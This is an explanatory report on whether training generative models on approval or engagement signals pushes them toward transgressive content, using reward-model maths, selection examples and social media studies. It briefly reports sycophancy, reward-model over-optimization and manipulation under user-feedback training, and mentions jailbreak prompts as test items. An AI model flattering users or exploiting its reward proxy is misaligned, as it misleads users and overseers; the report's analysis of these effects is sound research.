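# Does Optimizing for Crowd Approval Push Generative Models Toward Transgressive Content?

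## What the question asks and how approval becomes a training signal

Generative models are programs that write text or make pictures on request. Developers often tune them on what crowds like, as measured by upvotes, hearts, thumbs or choices between two answers. Some researchers suspect that this tuning teaches models to shock people, while others suspect that it teaches them to flatter.

Suppose a developer wants to make a language model funnier by rewarding it for upvotes. An obvious source of votes is r/Jokes, a Reddit forum where readers vote jokes up or down. Weller and Seppi (2020), in *The rJokes Dataset*, collected more than 550,000 of its jokes with their scores. Half scored 5 or less, about a fifth never earned an upvote, and the top joke scored 136,353. Readers cannot vote on every draft a model writes during training, so the developer trains a second model on the old jokes to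 predict the score of each new one, and uses that prediction as the reward. Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement Undermines Safety*, built a scorer of this kind. They gave six language models 10,000 joke set-ups, drew five punchlines per set-up from each model, and picked the punchline with the highest predicted score.

A pun about a Fibonacci conference as big as the last two put together earned 20,930 upvotes on r/Jokes, and it seems unlikely to offend anyone. But Weller and Seppi also report that most of the jokes their software rated as negative in sentiment were too explicit to print. The forum has plenty of both kinds. This report asks whether rewarding a model for approval moves it from inoffensive jokes toward explicit ones, and whether the same happens with pictures, social media posts and chat assistants.

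### What counts as transgressive

Transgressive content breaks a norm of its audience or the wider public. Examples include insults, outrage at an opposing group, shock, sexual content nobody asked for, and taboo jokes. Platforms use a related term, borderline content, for material that comes close to breaking their rules but does not.

The definition depends on norms, which differ from one forum to the next. Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, studied 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 large Reddit forums over ten months. For each forum, they trained a classifier to predict what its moderators would remove. They then ran every comment through every classifier to estimate whether other forums would have removed it. Personal attacks, misogyny and racist or homophobic abuse broke norms nearly everywhere, while mocking a religion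 or a nationality broke them only in certain groups of forums.

People inside a single audience differ too. In an experiment reported in *Benign Violations* (McGraw and Warren, 2010), students read about a church that raffled off a Hummer SUV to promote itself. The story amused 92% of those who never attended church and 62% of churchgoers, but it also disgusted about two thirds of each group. Only 39 students read this version, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The mixed reactions still pose a problem for counting votes, because an upvote from someone who finds a joke both funny and offensive records only the amusement.

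One crowd's taste also doesn't reliably carry over to another. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, trained a model to predict which of two jokes people would prefer. After training on Reddit votes, it was right 83% of the time on Reddit, but only 52% and 51% of the time on two other collections of judgements, where guessing gives 50%. Those collections had different jokes as well as different judges, so audience is not the whole explanation. A model trained on paid assessors' judgements did better in the other direction, with 72% on Reddit, which suggests that some of what makes a joke work is shared across audiences.

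Researchers cannot read millions of outputs, so they use automatic measures. A toxicity score is a classifier's estimate of how likely readers are to see a text as rude, hateful or threatening. A probe is an automatic test that labels outputs as harmful or not, often by putting a fixed question to another language model. Both can miss how a particular community uses words. In interviews for *Needling Through the Threads* (2025), a moderator of a video-game forum pointed out that "toxic" phrases can be praise there.

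Studies of "harmful" output also tend to group transgression with quite different faults, such as stating falsehoods politely, complying with requests the model should have refused, and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users regardless of the truth. A chatbot that praises a hopeless business plan has broken no taboo, so an experiment that produces such a chatbot is poor evidence that optimizing for approval makes models transgressive.

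### Votes, clicks and what people say they want

"What crowds like" can be measured in at least three ways. An approval signal is a recorded act that normally expresses liking, such as a like, an upvote, a thumbs-up, or choosing one of two outputs. An engagement signal is any recorded reaction, whether or not it expresses liking, including likes, replies, clicks, viewing time and return visits. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) lists both upvotes and downvotes as forms of engagement. A stated preference is what people say they want to see when asked.

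The choice among them can reverse a ranking. Take two imaginary jokes:

| | Upvotes | Downvotes | Replies | Upvotes minus downvotes | All reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild pun | 100 | 5 | 10 | 95 | 115 |
| Ethnic joke | 300 | 280 | 400 | 20 | 980 |

The pun is well ahead of the ethnic joke on Reddit's score, which is upvotes minus downvotes. But the ethnic joke got more than eight times as many total reactions as the pun and three times as many upvotes. Upvotes are the only count of approval available on a site with no downvote button.

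A survey might give yet another answer. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, contrast stated preferences with "revealed" ones, meaning what behaviour suggests a person wants. They attribute the gap to people scrolling in a fast, automatic frame of mind but answering questions in a slower, more reflective one. In a 2018 note that Cunningham and colleagues quote, Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that engagement rises as a post nears the limit of what the rules allow, even among people who later report disliking it. His remark concerns engagement and stated preference, and leaves open what happens to likes.

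Chat assistants produce the same range of signals. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked at Meta with the company's own chatbot. The signals they considered include thumbs up and down, whether the user continues the conversation, the mood of the user's next message, and whether the user returns the next day. They chose the "Love" reaction, a heart that a user can attach to a reply. About one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so what a model learns from hearts comes from a small fraction of its conversations.

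### Four routes into a model

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons for companies to use such signals: user feedback is free, satisfied users use the product more, and developers can fit the model to each person's tastes. The crowd's reaction reaches the model through one or more of four routes.

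The simplest way to turn approval into a training signal is to choose popular text as training data. In *PopALM*, Yu, Li and Xu (2024) wanted a model that would write the kind of reply people like most on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, so they trained it to reproduce, word by word, the top ten comments under each post. Likes determine only which comments are included, so a comment with 400 likes counts as much as one with 7,000. Comments that nobody liked are left out, so the model has no examples of what to avoid.

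A second route keeps the comparison between better- and worse-liked outputs. The developer trains a reward model, a model that learns from human choices to give any output a score, which then stands in for the crowd during training. Yu and colleagues did this too, pairing top comments with less-liked ones under the same post. The usual formula, which two statisticians, Bradley and Terry, published in 1952, turns a pair of scores into a probability:

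$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores of the two outputs. If joke A scores 2 and joke B scores 1, the difference is 1, and the probability that a reader prefers A is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability. A high score therefore does not mean that a joke is good in any absolute sense.

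Training works backwards through the formula, adjusting the scores until the choices people made come out as probable. The penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual winner. With the scores above, the penalty is about 0.31 if readers preferred A and 1.31 if they preferred B, and the larger penalty changes the scores more. The scores don't record why people made a choice, so a joke that wins because it is clever can finish with the same score as one that wins because it is cruel. Yu and colleagues acknowledge a further problem with like counts, which depend on the author and the time of posting as well as on the words.

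The developer then repeatedly generates outputs with the language model, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This is commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) is a book-length introduction. Developers often add a KL penalty, a training term that penalizes the model for moving away from its starting version and so limits how much optimizing for reward changes it.

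The reward doesn't have to come from comparisons, or even from liking. Han and colleagues trained their reward model on a million replies, each labeled by whether it had received a heart, and combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. *RLNVR* (2025) takes its reward from engagement figures on the social network Bluesky. *Comedic Fool's Gold* (Larson, 2026) uses no human audience in its training runs. Part of its reward is the probability that another language model, continuing the conversation as a participant, will begin its next message with laughter. Results from these set-ups bear on the question to different degrees, since only Han and colleagues start from a real person's act of approval.

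The third route, best-of-n selection, means producing n outputs and keeping the one with the highest score. Dogra and colleagues selected from five punchlines. Tikhonov and Ivanov, in a contest for computer-written humour, generated 50 candidates for each task and used their preference predictor to choose one. Selection changes which outputs reach the reader but leaves the language model unchanged. Without the selector, the old behaviour returns, unless the developer also trains the model on the winners, as Han and colleagues did with the best of four replies.

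The last route needs no reward model or special training, because people or companies just keep whichever version performs best. Platforms routinely run experiments that give some users a new version while the rest keep the old one. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "launch objective" for the figures that inform the decision to release a feature, typically after one or two weeks of testing. Han and colleagues compared three versions of their chatbot this way, with at least a million prompts for each. They also recommend scoring a candidate's answers to a fixed set of prompts before release, and holding it back if the predicted rate of hearts falls. Engineers may have altered the model for reasons unrelated to hearts, but if they keep the well-liked versions, approval still shapes the product, and nobody will find it by reading the training code. A person who runs a joke account and reuses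 whichever prompt got the most likes does the same thing on a small scale.

### Three rival predictions

The predictions differ on drift. Drift is a rise in the share or severity of transgressive outputs during optimization, compared with the starting model on the same prompts, so a model that is as crude at the end as it was at the start has not drifted. Best-of-n selection never changes the model, so the equivalent comparison is between the chosen outputs and the whole batch.

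One prediction is that transgressive content wins more approval. Dogra and colleagues hypothesize that jokes with more stereotyping or toxicity will get higher humour ratings, and they suspect that models rely on such material as a shortcut to surprise. If the prediction holds beyond jokes, models should drift toward transgressive content by all four routes, and the drift should grow as developers optimize harder for approval.

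Another prediction is that approval favours pleasing, compliant or bland output, so the share of transgressive output stays level or falls. Williams and colleagues point out that people may reward answers that support their own biases, and someone who feels insulted has reason to withhold approval. The two predictions can be hard to tell apart when a user airs a hateful opinion and the model warmly agrees, because the reply is transgressive but results from sycophancy. The useful test is whether the model also writes such things for users who did not invite them.

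The remaining prediction is that the result depends on which reactions developers count, whose reactions they are, and how developers add them up. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a version of this idea, that one community can value a comment that another penalizes. Researchers could test the prediction by keeping the model and prompts fixed while switching from upvotes to replies, from one forum's voters to another's, or from net scores to upvotes alone. The amount of drift, and perhaps its direction, should change. If models drift toward transgression about equally whatever developers count and whoever votes, this prediction is wrong and the first one is right.

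## Why shocking content can win a popularity count, and when it loses

Which of the three predictions holds depends partly on people's tastes and partly on how a developer counts votes, how many candidates compete and how strongly training optimizes for approval. The same audience with the same opinions can therefore push a model toward edgy content or away from it. Every figure for mild or edgy content in this section is invented unless the text names a study.

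### What goes into the count

Suppose 1,000 people see a mild post and an edgy one. The mild post gets 300 likes, 20 downvotes and 15 replies. The edgy post gets 380 likes, 350 downvotes and 90 replies. As with the earlier pun and ethnic joke, the edgy post wins on likes and replies but loses, 30 to 280, on likes minus downvotes.

If each downvote cancels even a quarter of a like, the mild post leads by 295 to 292.5. If the developer also adds a point per reply, a downvote has to cancel nearly half a like before the mild post moves ahead, even though many of the replies may be complaints. A site with no downvote button can't subtract downvotes at either rate, because its records don't distinguish the 350 people who disliked the edgy post from people who scrolled past it.

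When people choose between two outputs, those 350 people can vote against the edgy post. Suppose they all pick the mild post, and the 380 who liked the edgy one all pick that. The mild post then wins if more than 150 of the other 270 choose it. Two-way choices therefore capture dislike, which likes alone do not, but they don't capture its strength, since a deeply offended person gets one vote, the same as someone with a slight preference.

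### Picking winners

Selection can favour edgy content even when readers like it less on average. Suppose mild jokes have an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which is roughly the typical distance from the average. Edgy jokes average −0.3 with a standard deviation of 1.5, so more of them are hits and more are flops. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the best joke in a batch should score as follows:

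| Jokes in the batch | Best mild joke | Best edgy joke |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.44 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The expected best score in a batch is the average plus the standard deviation times a factor that depends only on batch size. The factor rises from 0.56 for two jokes to 2.51 for a hundred. The edgy jokes' average is 0.3 lower whatever the batch size, but the benefit of their wider spread grows with the batch, so their expected best score is higher in batches of three or more.

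When half the jokes in a pool are edgy, edgy jokes make up 46% of those scoring above 0 and 91% of those scoring above 3. They also make up 96% of those scoring below −3. A developer who keeps only the high-scoring jokes never sees the low-scoring ones and would conclude that edginess makes jokes better, although in this example it lowers the average score.

The wide spread can come from the jokes or from luck in who rates them. Suppose the jokes within each group are equally good, the mild ones are slightly better than the edgy ones, and readers disagree more about the edgy ones. Individual ratings have a standard deviation of 3 for mild jokes and 4.5 for edgy ones. Averaging over nine readers divides those figures by three, which gives the same spreads as before, 1 and 1.5, and the same winners. But the winning edgy joke is now no better than any other edgy joke, and it won because its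 nine readers happened to enjoy that kind of joke. With 900 readers per joke, the spreads shrink to 0.1 and 0.15, and the top-rated of 100 mild jokes beats the top-rated edgy joke, 0.25 to 0.08.

More raters remove the luck, but they don't stop edgy jokes from winning if some really are big hits. A ceiling on the score does limit those jokes. If the score is the share of readers who approve, the maximum is 100%, and a joke that divides a large audience can't reach it.

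Reward models also make errors, and selection favors the outputs they overrate. Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* describes an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which a large reward model stood in for human judges and labelled the training data for smaller reward models. As the researchers optimized harder against a small model, its score kept rising, while the large model's score peaked and then fell. This happened with both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. The experiment did not concern offensive content, but if a reward model scores edgy jokes more erratically than mild ones, its errors widen the spread of their scores, and strong selection will pick the overrated ones.

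### How hard the developer trains

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is a smoother version of the same pressure. The developer maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting values. A small β means a weak penalty. At the best compromise, moving a little probability from one output to another gains nothing, which requires that

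$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

has the same value for every output $y$. Here $r(y)$ is the reward, $\pi_0(y)$ the starting probability and $\pi(y)$ the trained one. Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives the formula that Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive for the ideal result of training:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

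Training multiplies the starting probability of each output by exp(reward/β), then rescales using the constant $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose 1% of a model's jokes are edgy, each edgy joke earns 1 more point of reward than each mild one, and β is 0.25. The starting odds of an edgy joke are 1 to 99. Training multiplies these odds by $e^4$, or about 54.6, so the new odds are 54.6 to 99 and the edgy share is about 36%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 1-point advantage means that 73% of readers prefer the edgy joke, so this increase takes a clear majority but not near-unanimity.

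The formula is just as powerful in the other direction. This table gives the edgy share after training, starting from 1%:

| β | Edgy jokes score 1 higher | Same score | Edgy jokes score 1 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 1% | 0.37% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 1% | 0.14% |
| 0.25 | 36% | 1% | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 1% | under 0.0001% |

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this arithmetic turns linear differences in reward into exponential differences in probability, while outputs with equal rewards keep their starting proportions however weak the penalty is. Edgy content that is only as popular as mild content should therefore not gain or lose share relative to it.

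If the penalty is weak enough, even a tiny majority can make a rare answer common. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, imagine that 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% the other. The gap in reward is then only 0.04. At β = 0.01, this has the same effect as a gap of 1 at β = 0.25, and again raises an answer's probability from 1% to 36%. Xiao and colleagues show that with no penalty, the optimal model always gives the majority's answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related point that a KL penalty opposes this pull toward the top-scoring output but does not remove it, so developers have to tune the penalty carefully.

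The formula describes the result of training if it runs to the end. Developers often stop earlier, which limits how much the model changes, but Xiao and colleagues note that training still moves the model toward the same result.

Best-of-n selection can produce a similar shift. If every edgy joke outscored every mild one, keeping the best of 44 would also yield an edgy joke 36% of the time, because that is the chance that a batch of 44 contains at least one. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compares the two methods using 8,192 sampled responses for each prompt. As the amount of comparison data grew, quality improved in the same pattern whether the researchers kept the best response or reweighted all of them by the exponential formula.

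The table assumes that all edgy jokes earn the same reward. If their rewards vary, their share can grow despite a lower average. With the earlier scores, where edgy jokes average −0.3 and have the wider spread, a 1% starting share falls to 0.96% at β = 4 but rises to 1.4% at β = 1 and 6% at β = 0.5. As training gets stronger (lower β), the highest-scoring jokes matter more relative to the average. A developer who sees less edgy content after light training therefore can't assume that more training will reduce it further.

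### Who votes, and how a reward model merges their votes

Giving each joke one score, as we have so far, assumes that readers agree or that their disagreements average out. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what a reward model learns when this assumption fails. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the training data, such as who the rater is. They proved that a reward model trained in the standard way on choices affected by hidden context ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs.

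Under this rule, a majority's favourite can lose. Suppose 55 of 100 raters rank an edgy joke first, a mild one second and a bland one last. The other 45 rank the mild joke first and the edgy joke last.

| | Against edgy | Against mild | Against bland | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edgy joke | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Mild joke | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Bland joke | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

Most raters prefer the edgy joke to the mild one, but the mild joke gets the highest reward because everybody prefers it to the bland one. If the developer had left out the bland joke, the edgy joke would have won by 55 to 45. So the result depends on which other outputs the raters saw, as well as on what they like.

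The result also depends on who votes. If the 45 people who dislike the edgy joke are only half as likely to vote, fans make up 71% of the voters, so the edgy joke averages 71% and the mild one 64.5%. The ranking reverses even though nobody has changed their mind. On a forum, this could happen gradually as people who dislike the edgy jokes stop visiting.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar hypothetical example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer not to read about a grant for poorer students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The harm to the poorer students is much greater than the small inconvenience to the others, but comparisons record only which answer people preferred. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone.

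Ignoring intensity can also count against divisive content. In one of their simulations, half the raters gave the top fifth of options double value and the other half gave them none. Those options had the highest average value, but the learned scores followed the Borda count, which puts those options near the middle because half the raters ranked them last. An edgy joke with passionate fans and just as many critics would be underrated in the same way.

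They also trained reward models on real judgements, some about which answer was more helpful and others about which was less harmful. They tested the models on "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness judgements scored the harmful answer above a safe one 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness judgements and 25% for a model trained on both. These failures involve complying with harmful requests, so they are weak evidence about whether raters enjoy transgression, but they show how much the result can change with the question raters are asked.

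Paying people to rate outputs reduces the self-selection that occurs when people choose a forum for its jokes, but it introduces another kind. Korbak and colleagues point out that most studies of this kind of training had recruited raters only from the United States, or from there and Southeast Asia. In two of the studies they cite, raters agreed just 68% and 72% of the time, so a single score for each output hides a good deal of disagreement even in a paid group.

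### Attention, liking and the limits of a joke

Psychology gives some reasons to expect shocking content to attract attention, and weaker reasons to expect people to like it. Rozin and Royzman (2001), in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, argue that bad things usually affect people more strongly than equally good things, which is called negativity bias. They most emphasize cases where good and bad occur together. For example, a cockroach can ruin a delicious meal, but no food makes a heap of cockroaches appetizing. On this view, a cruel line should make a post more noticeable and lower people's opinion of the whole post. Engagement would then rise while approval fell, which is consistent with Facebook's remark about posts near the limit of its rules.

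Soroka, Fournier and Nir (2019), in *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news*, studied attention by showing real video news to people in 17 countries and measuring their bodily reactions. On average, people reacted more strongly to negative stories. The University of Michigan's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content* reports that some countries showed no statistically significant bias and that individuals varied a great deal. A stronger bodily reaction, such as sweating more, also doesn't necessarily mean that someone wants to upvote a story.

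Oosterwijk (2017), in *Choosing the negative*, found that people sometimes seek out unpleasant pictures. In her first main study, 50 students saw two small pictures for two seconds and then picked one to view at full size. Across three studies, participants chose violent or deadly scenes involving several people over neutral pictures 58% to 67% of the time, but chose close-ups of corpses and injuries only 35% to 43% of the time. When the alternative was a pleasant picture, even the violent scenes fell to 43% and 47%. Being shocking was not enough to make a picture the popular choice, and gory pictures were usually passed over. Oosterwijk also distinguishes wanting to see something from liking it, so her results apply more to clicks than to likes.

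In humour, breaking a norm may be part of what people like. According to the "benign violation" account that McGraw and Warren tested, people find something funny when it seems wrong or threatening yet acceptable at the same time. In one experiment, 38% of readers laughed at a story about a man who snorted his dead father's ashes, compared with 5% when he buried them. In another, a story about a man behaving obscenely with his kitten amused 61% of students when the kitten seemed content and 28% when it seemed distressed. Nearly everyone found the story disgusting either way. Only 36 students took part, but the result fits the idea that visible harm spoils a taboo joke.

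A joke can also fail by being too tame. McGraw, Warren and colleagues (2012), in *Too Close for Comfort, or Too Far to Care?*, told students about a woman who donated money by text message without realizing she would have to pay. When she lost nearly $2,000, students found the story funnier if they imagined her as a stranger (2.65 on a scale from 0 to 5) than as a friend (2.18). When she lost $50, they found it funnier if she was a friend (2.69) than a stranger (2.00). Distance made the serious loss seem more acceptable and the small one too trivial to laugh at.

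If this account is right, approval should rise with edginess up to a point and then fall. Training on approval would make a very bland model edgier and a very offensive one milder. Near the limit, a small change in wording or context could turn a joke people like into one they dislike. Approval scores for edgy jokes would therefore vary widely, which best-of-n selection favours.

The limit varies with the audience. A joke about a group is likely to seem more harmless to readers outside it, and Kant and Norman (2019), in *You Must Be Joking!*, argue that the theory has to account for the social distance between the teller, the listener and the joke. *Does a stronger moral identity lead to a more reserved sense of humor?* describes research in which people who believe that jokes are only jokes enjoy offensive ones more. It also acknowledges that the boundary of "benign" is hard to determine,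 which is a weakness when using the theory to predict votes. Unless researchers measure how offensive a joke seems before they count the laughs, they can explain any failure afterwards by calling the joke too tame or too offensive.

### When transgression should lose

Before any training starts, researchers can check most of the conditions under which transgressive content loses. People who dislike edgy content need a way to vote against it, by downvoting it or choosing an alternative, and enough of them have to vote. The alternatives should include something mild that nearly everyone likes. Each output needs enough raters that it can't rank first just because it drew an unusually favorable panel. If the developer selects or trains hard for high scores, the best edgy outputs also have to score below the best mild ones, because they can win even when edgy content scores low on average. For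 jokes, including people close to the targets among the voters should also help.

Most of these conditions probably hold when paid raters choose between two answers to an ordinary question. Probably none of them hold for a joke page on a site without downvotes, where readers came for edgy jokes and the owner keeps only the most popular ones.

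## What likes, replies and viewing time reward on social platforms

Social media companies rank posts by the reactions they expect each one to get. This is best-of-n selection on a huge scale, since the platform scores the posts it could show a reader and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top. Research on the results has mostly looked at Facebook and Twitter (now X). It covers insults and political hostility much better than sexual content or taboo jokes, so it addresses only part of the question about transgression. But some studies compare one signal with another, which isn't possible in an experiment that trains a model on a single reward.

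### Facebook's claim about the edge of the rules

Mark Zuckerberg wrote in *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement*, a note published on 15 November 2018, that engagement rises as posts approach the limit of the rules, even when people later say they dislike them. The full text is in an email from a Facebook employee to Dutch officials, released by the Dutch health ministry (VWS, 2020). Zuckerberg attributed the finding to the company's own research and said that it held for almost every category of content. Photos with revealing clothing or suggestive poses had drawn more engagement than other photos until Facebook began showing them to fewer people. The same was true of offensive posts that fell short of the company's definition of hate speech.

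Zuckerberg's claim is probably the best-known evidence that engagement rewards transgression, but it is hard to check because he didn't say how many posts he was describing, how large the increase was or which reactions he was counting. He repeated the claim to journalists that day, again without figures, according to a transcript from Facebook (2018). The claim reflects badly on the company's product, which is a reason to believe it, but it also helped justify the policy he was announcing of demoting borderline posts.

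Zuckerberg added that the pattern appears wherever Facebook draws the line. This could happen even if people aren't attracted to the forbidden itself. If engagement rises with how sensational a post is, it will rise toward any line set on that scale. Stricter rules would then remove the most extreme posts but leave the incentive unchanged, as Zuckerberg also concluded.

He also wrote that Facebook was most focused on the borderline categories of clickbait and misinformation. Those are mainly failures of accuracy. Only the photos and offensive posts in his claim concern transgression as this report defines it.

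### What Twitter's ranking selected

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied Twitter's ranking algorithm from outside the company. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who took part 1,730 times in all. Each time, they collected the ten tweets that the algorithm would have put at the top of the person's feed, using a browser extension, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person about every tweet, including what emotions its author expressed, whether it was political, whether its author was attacking political opponents and whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

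The second set is a sensible baseline because it reflects whom people chose to follow. Earlier studies had found that emotional or hostile posts get more engagement, but people who follow angry accounts will see and like angry posts whatever the algorithm does.

Compared with that baseline, the algorithm chose tweets that expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. Sadness and anxiety rose by about half as much. Authors' hostility to their own political opponents, who were sometimes on the reader's side, rose by 0.24 standard deviations, and so did partisanship. The percentages for political tweets are easier to picture:

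| Political tweets that expressed | Most recent | Chosen by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 52% | 62% |
| Hostility to the author's opponents | 38% | 46% |

The political tweets the algorithm showed were about a fifth more likely to be hostile than those in the baseline, where well over a third were already hostile.

Across all tweets, readers slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the most recent ones, by 0.18. Readers reported more happiness after seeing the algorithm's tweets, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety, and anger rose the most. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm's tweets to leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their ranking systems for whether people keep coming back.

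These answers give some support to the second half of Zuckerberg's claim, that people engage with things they would rather not see. But readers' stated preferences did not exclude all hostility. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by what readers said they wanted, the hostility that disappeared was mostly toward the reader's own side, while attacks on the reader's opponents remained.

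The audit can't show which signal was responsible, because it measured the output of the whole ranking. In April 2023 Twitter's ranking combined predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including reposts, replies, watching a video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. A developer who used only the likes from Twitter's records might get more hostility than the audit found, less, or none.

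### Likes and replies come apart

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined each signal separately in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users of X, matched to the population on ethnicity, gender and party. Each participant reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition, or conformity to rules, from a standard psychological scale. A language model trained on human judgements then labelled the values expressed in posts from their feeds.

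With both pieces of information, the researchers could compare two rankings of the values. The first ordered the values by how much a person said they mattered to them, and the second by how strongly they predicted some event, such as a post getting a like or the algorithm promoting it. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

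| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replies | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Promotion by the algorithm | −0.23 | −0.04 |

People liked and reposted things that broadly fitted their values, but their replies had almost no relation to those values. The accounts they followed also fitted their values reasonably well (average correlation 0.30), so the mismatch arose when the algorithm chose among those accounts' posts. In a second study, the correlation for algorithmic promotion was again clearly negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04).

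Epstein and colleagues suggest that the algorithm learned the mismatch from replies. Replies made up only 6.8% of the reactions they recorded, but they cite company documentation in which a predicted reply can count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. A rare reaction with that much weight can decide the ranking. In an invented example, a reader has an 8% chance of liking a mild post and a 0.1% chance of replying to it, compared with 4% and 0.4% for a provocative post. If a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, the provocative post scores higher on these two reactions combined.

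| | Points from likes | Points from replies (× 27) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild post | 8 | 2.7 | 10.7 |
| Provocative post | 4 | 10.8 | 14.8 |

The provocative post ranks higher even though readers are half as likely to like it. When a reader replies to argue with its author, that leads the algorithm to show more posts of the same kind. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes a similar point from Nikita Bier, a former head of product at X, who responded to the study by saying that the reply predictor was the largest contributor to "ragebait" before the company changed it.

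This is the most direct evidence that approval signals and engagement signals reward different content, but it has two weaknesses. The first is the small sample of 961 labelled reactions from 149 people. If the 6.8% refers to that set, the row for replies is based on only about 65 replies, split between two parties. Epstein and colleagues themselves say the mechanism still needs to be tested causally and with more data.

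The other weakness, which matters more here, is that a mismatch in values isn't the same as hostility. The values that X's algorithm promoted most were conformity to rules, security of society, and tradition, while caring was among those it demoted. A polite post praising tradition could match a Democrat's values poorly without insulting anybody, and someone may like a vicious attack on their opponents because it agrees with their beliefs. So the study gives good reason to think that likes express people's convictions better than replies do, but it doesn't show how often the posts expressing those convictions are insulting.

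### Taking the toxic posts away

An experiment can test the effect of hostility more directly by hiding hostile content and measuring what people then do less. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 742 people in July 2022, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension. After two weeks of recording, the extension spent six weeks hiding toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen half of the participants, who were not told. It hid any text with a toxicity score above 0.3, the level at which about three in ten people would call the text toxic.

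The extension hid about 7% of posts and comments, and the average toxicity of what people saw fell by 73%. These were the effects per person per day, compared with people whose feeds the extension left alone:

| | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time | −1.3 minutes (−9%) | no clear change | −0.6 minutes (−7%) |
| Separate visits | no clear change | −1.4 | −0.9 |
| Clicks to open comments | −24% | −13% | – |
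| Likes, posts and reposts | −0.55 (weak evidence) | no clear change | +0.16 (weak evidence) |

When toxic posts were removed, signals that other users can't see, such as time, visits and clicks, mostly fell, but public actions barely changed. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that people may read toxic posts but avoid liking or reposting them because that can look like an endorsement. On YouTube, likes and posts may even have increased after toxic comments were removed. This result is only marginally significant, but it is the closest these experiments come to showing that toxicity reduces likes.

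The last row is a crude measure, though. It combines likes with people's own posts, and Facebook's reactions include an angry face as well as a thumbs-up. It also counts activity per person rather than likes per toxic post, the number a developer would most want. If a toxic post earned exactly as many likes as the post that replaced it, the total would not change.

The effect on time spent is modest but large enough to matter to a company. Facebook users also saw 27% fewer advertisements. With more cautious margins of error, the overall fall in engagement passes only a looser test of significance. The latest revision by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, from May 2026, keeps the main conclusions that users spent less time, viewed less content and moved to some extent to other social media sites.

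Engagement fell more among people whose feeds had already been more toxic than average. These people may have enjoyed toxic posts, or at least tolerated them. Either way, a platform that measures engagement would learn about toxicity mainly from people who are less put off by it than others.

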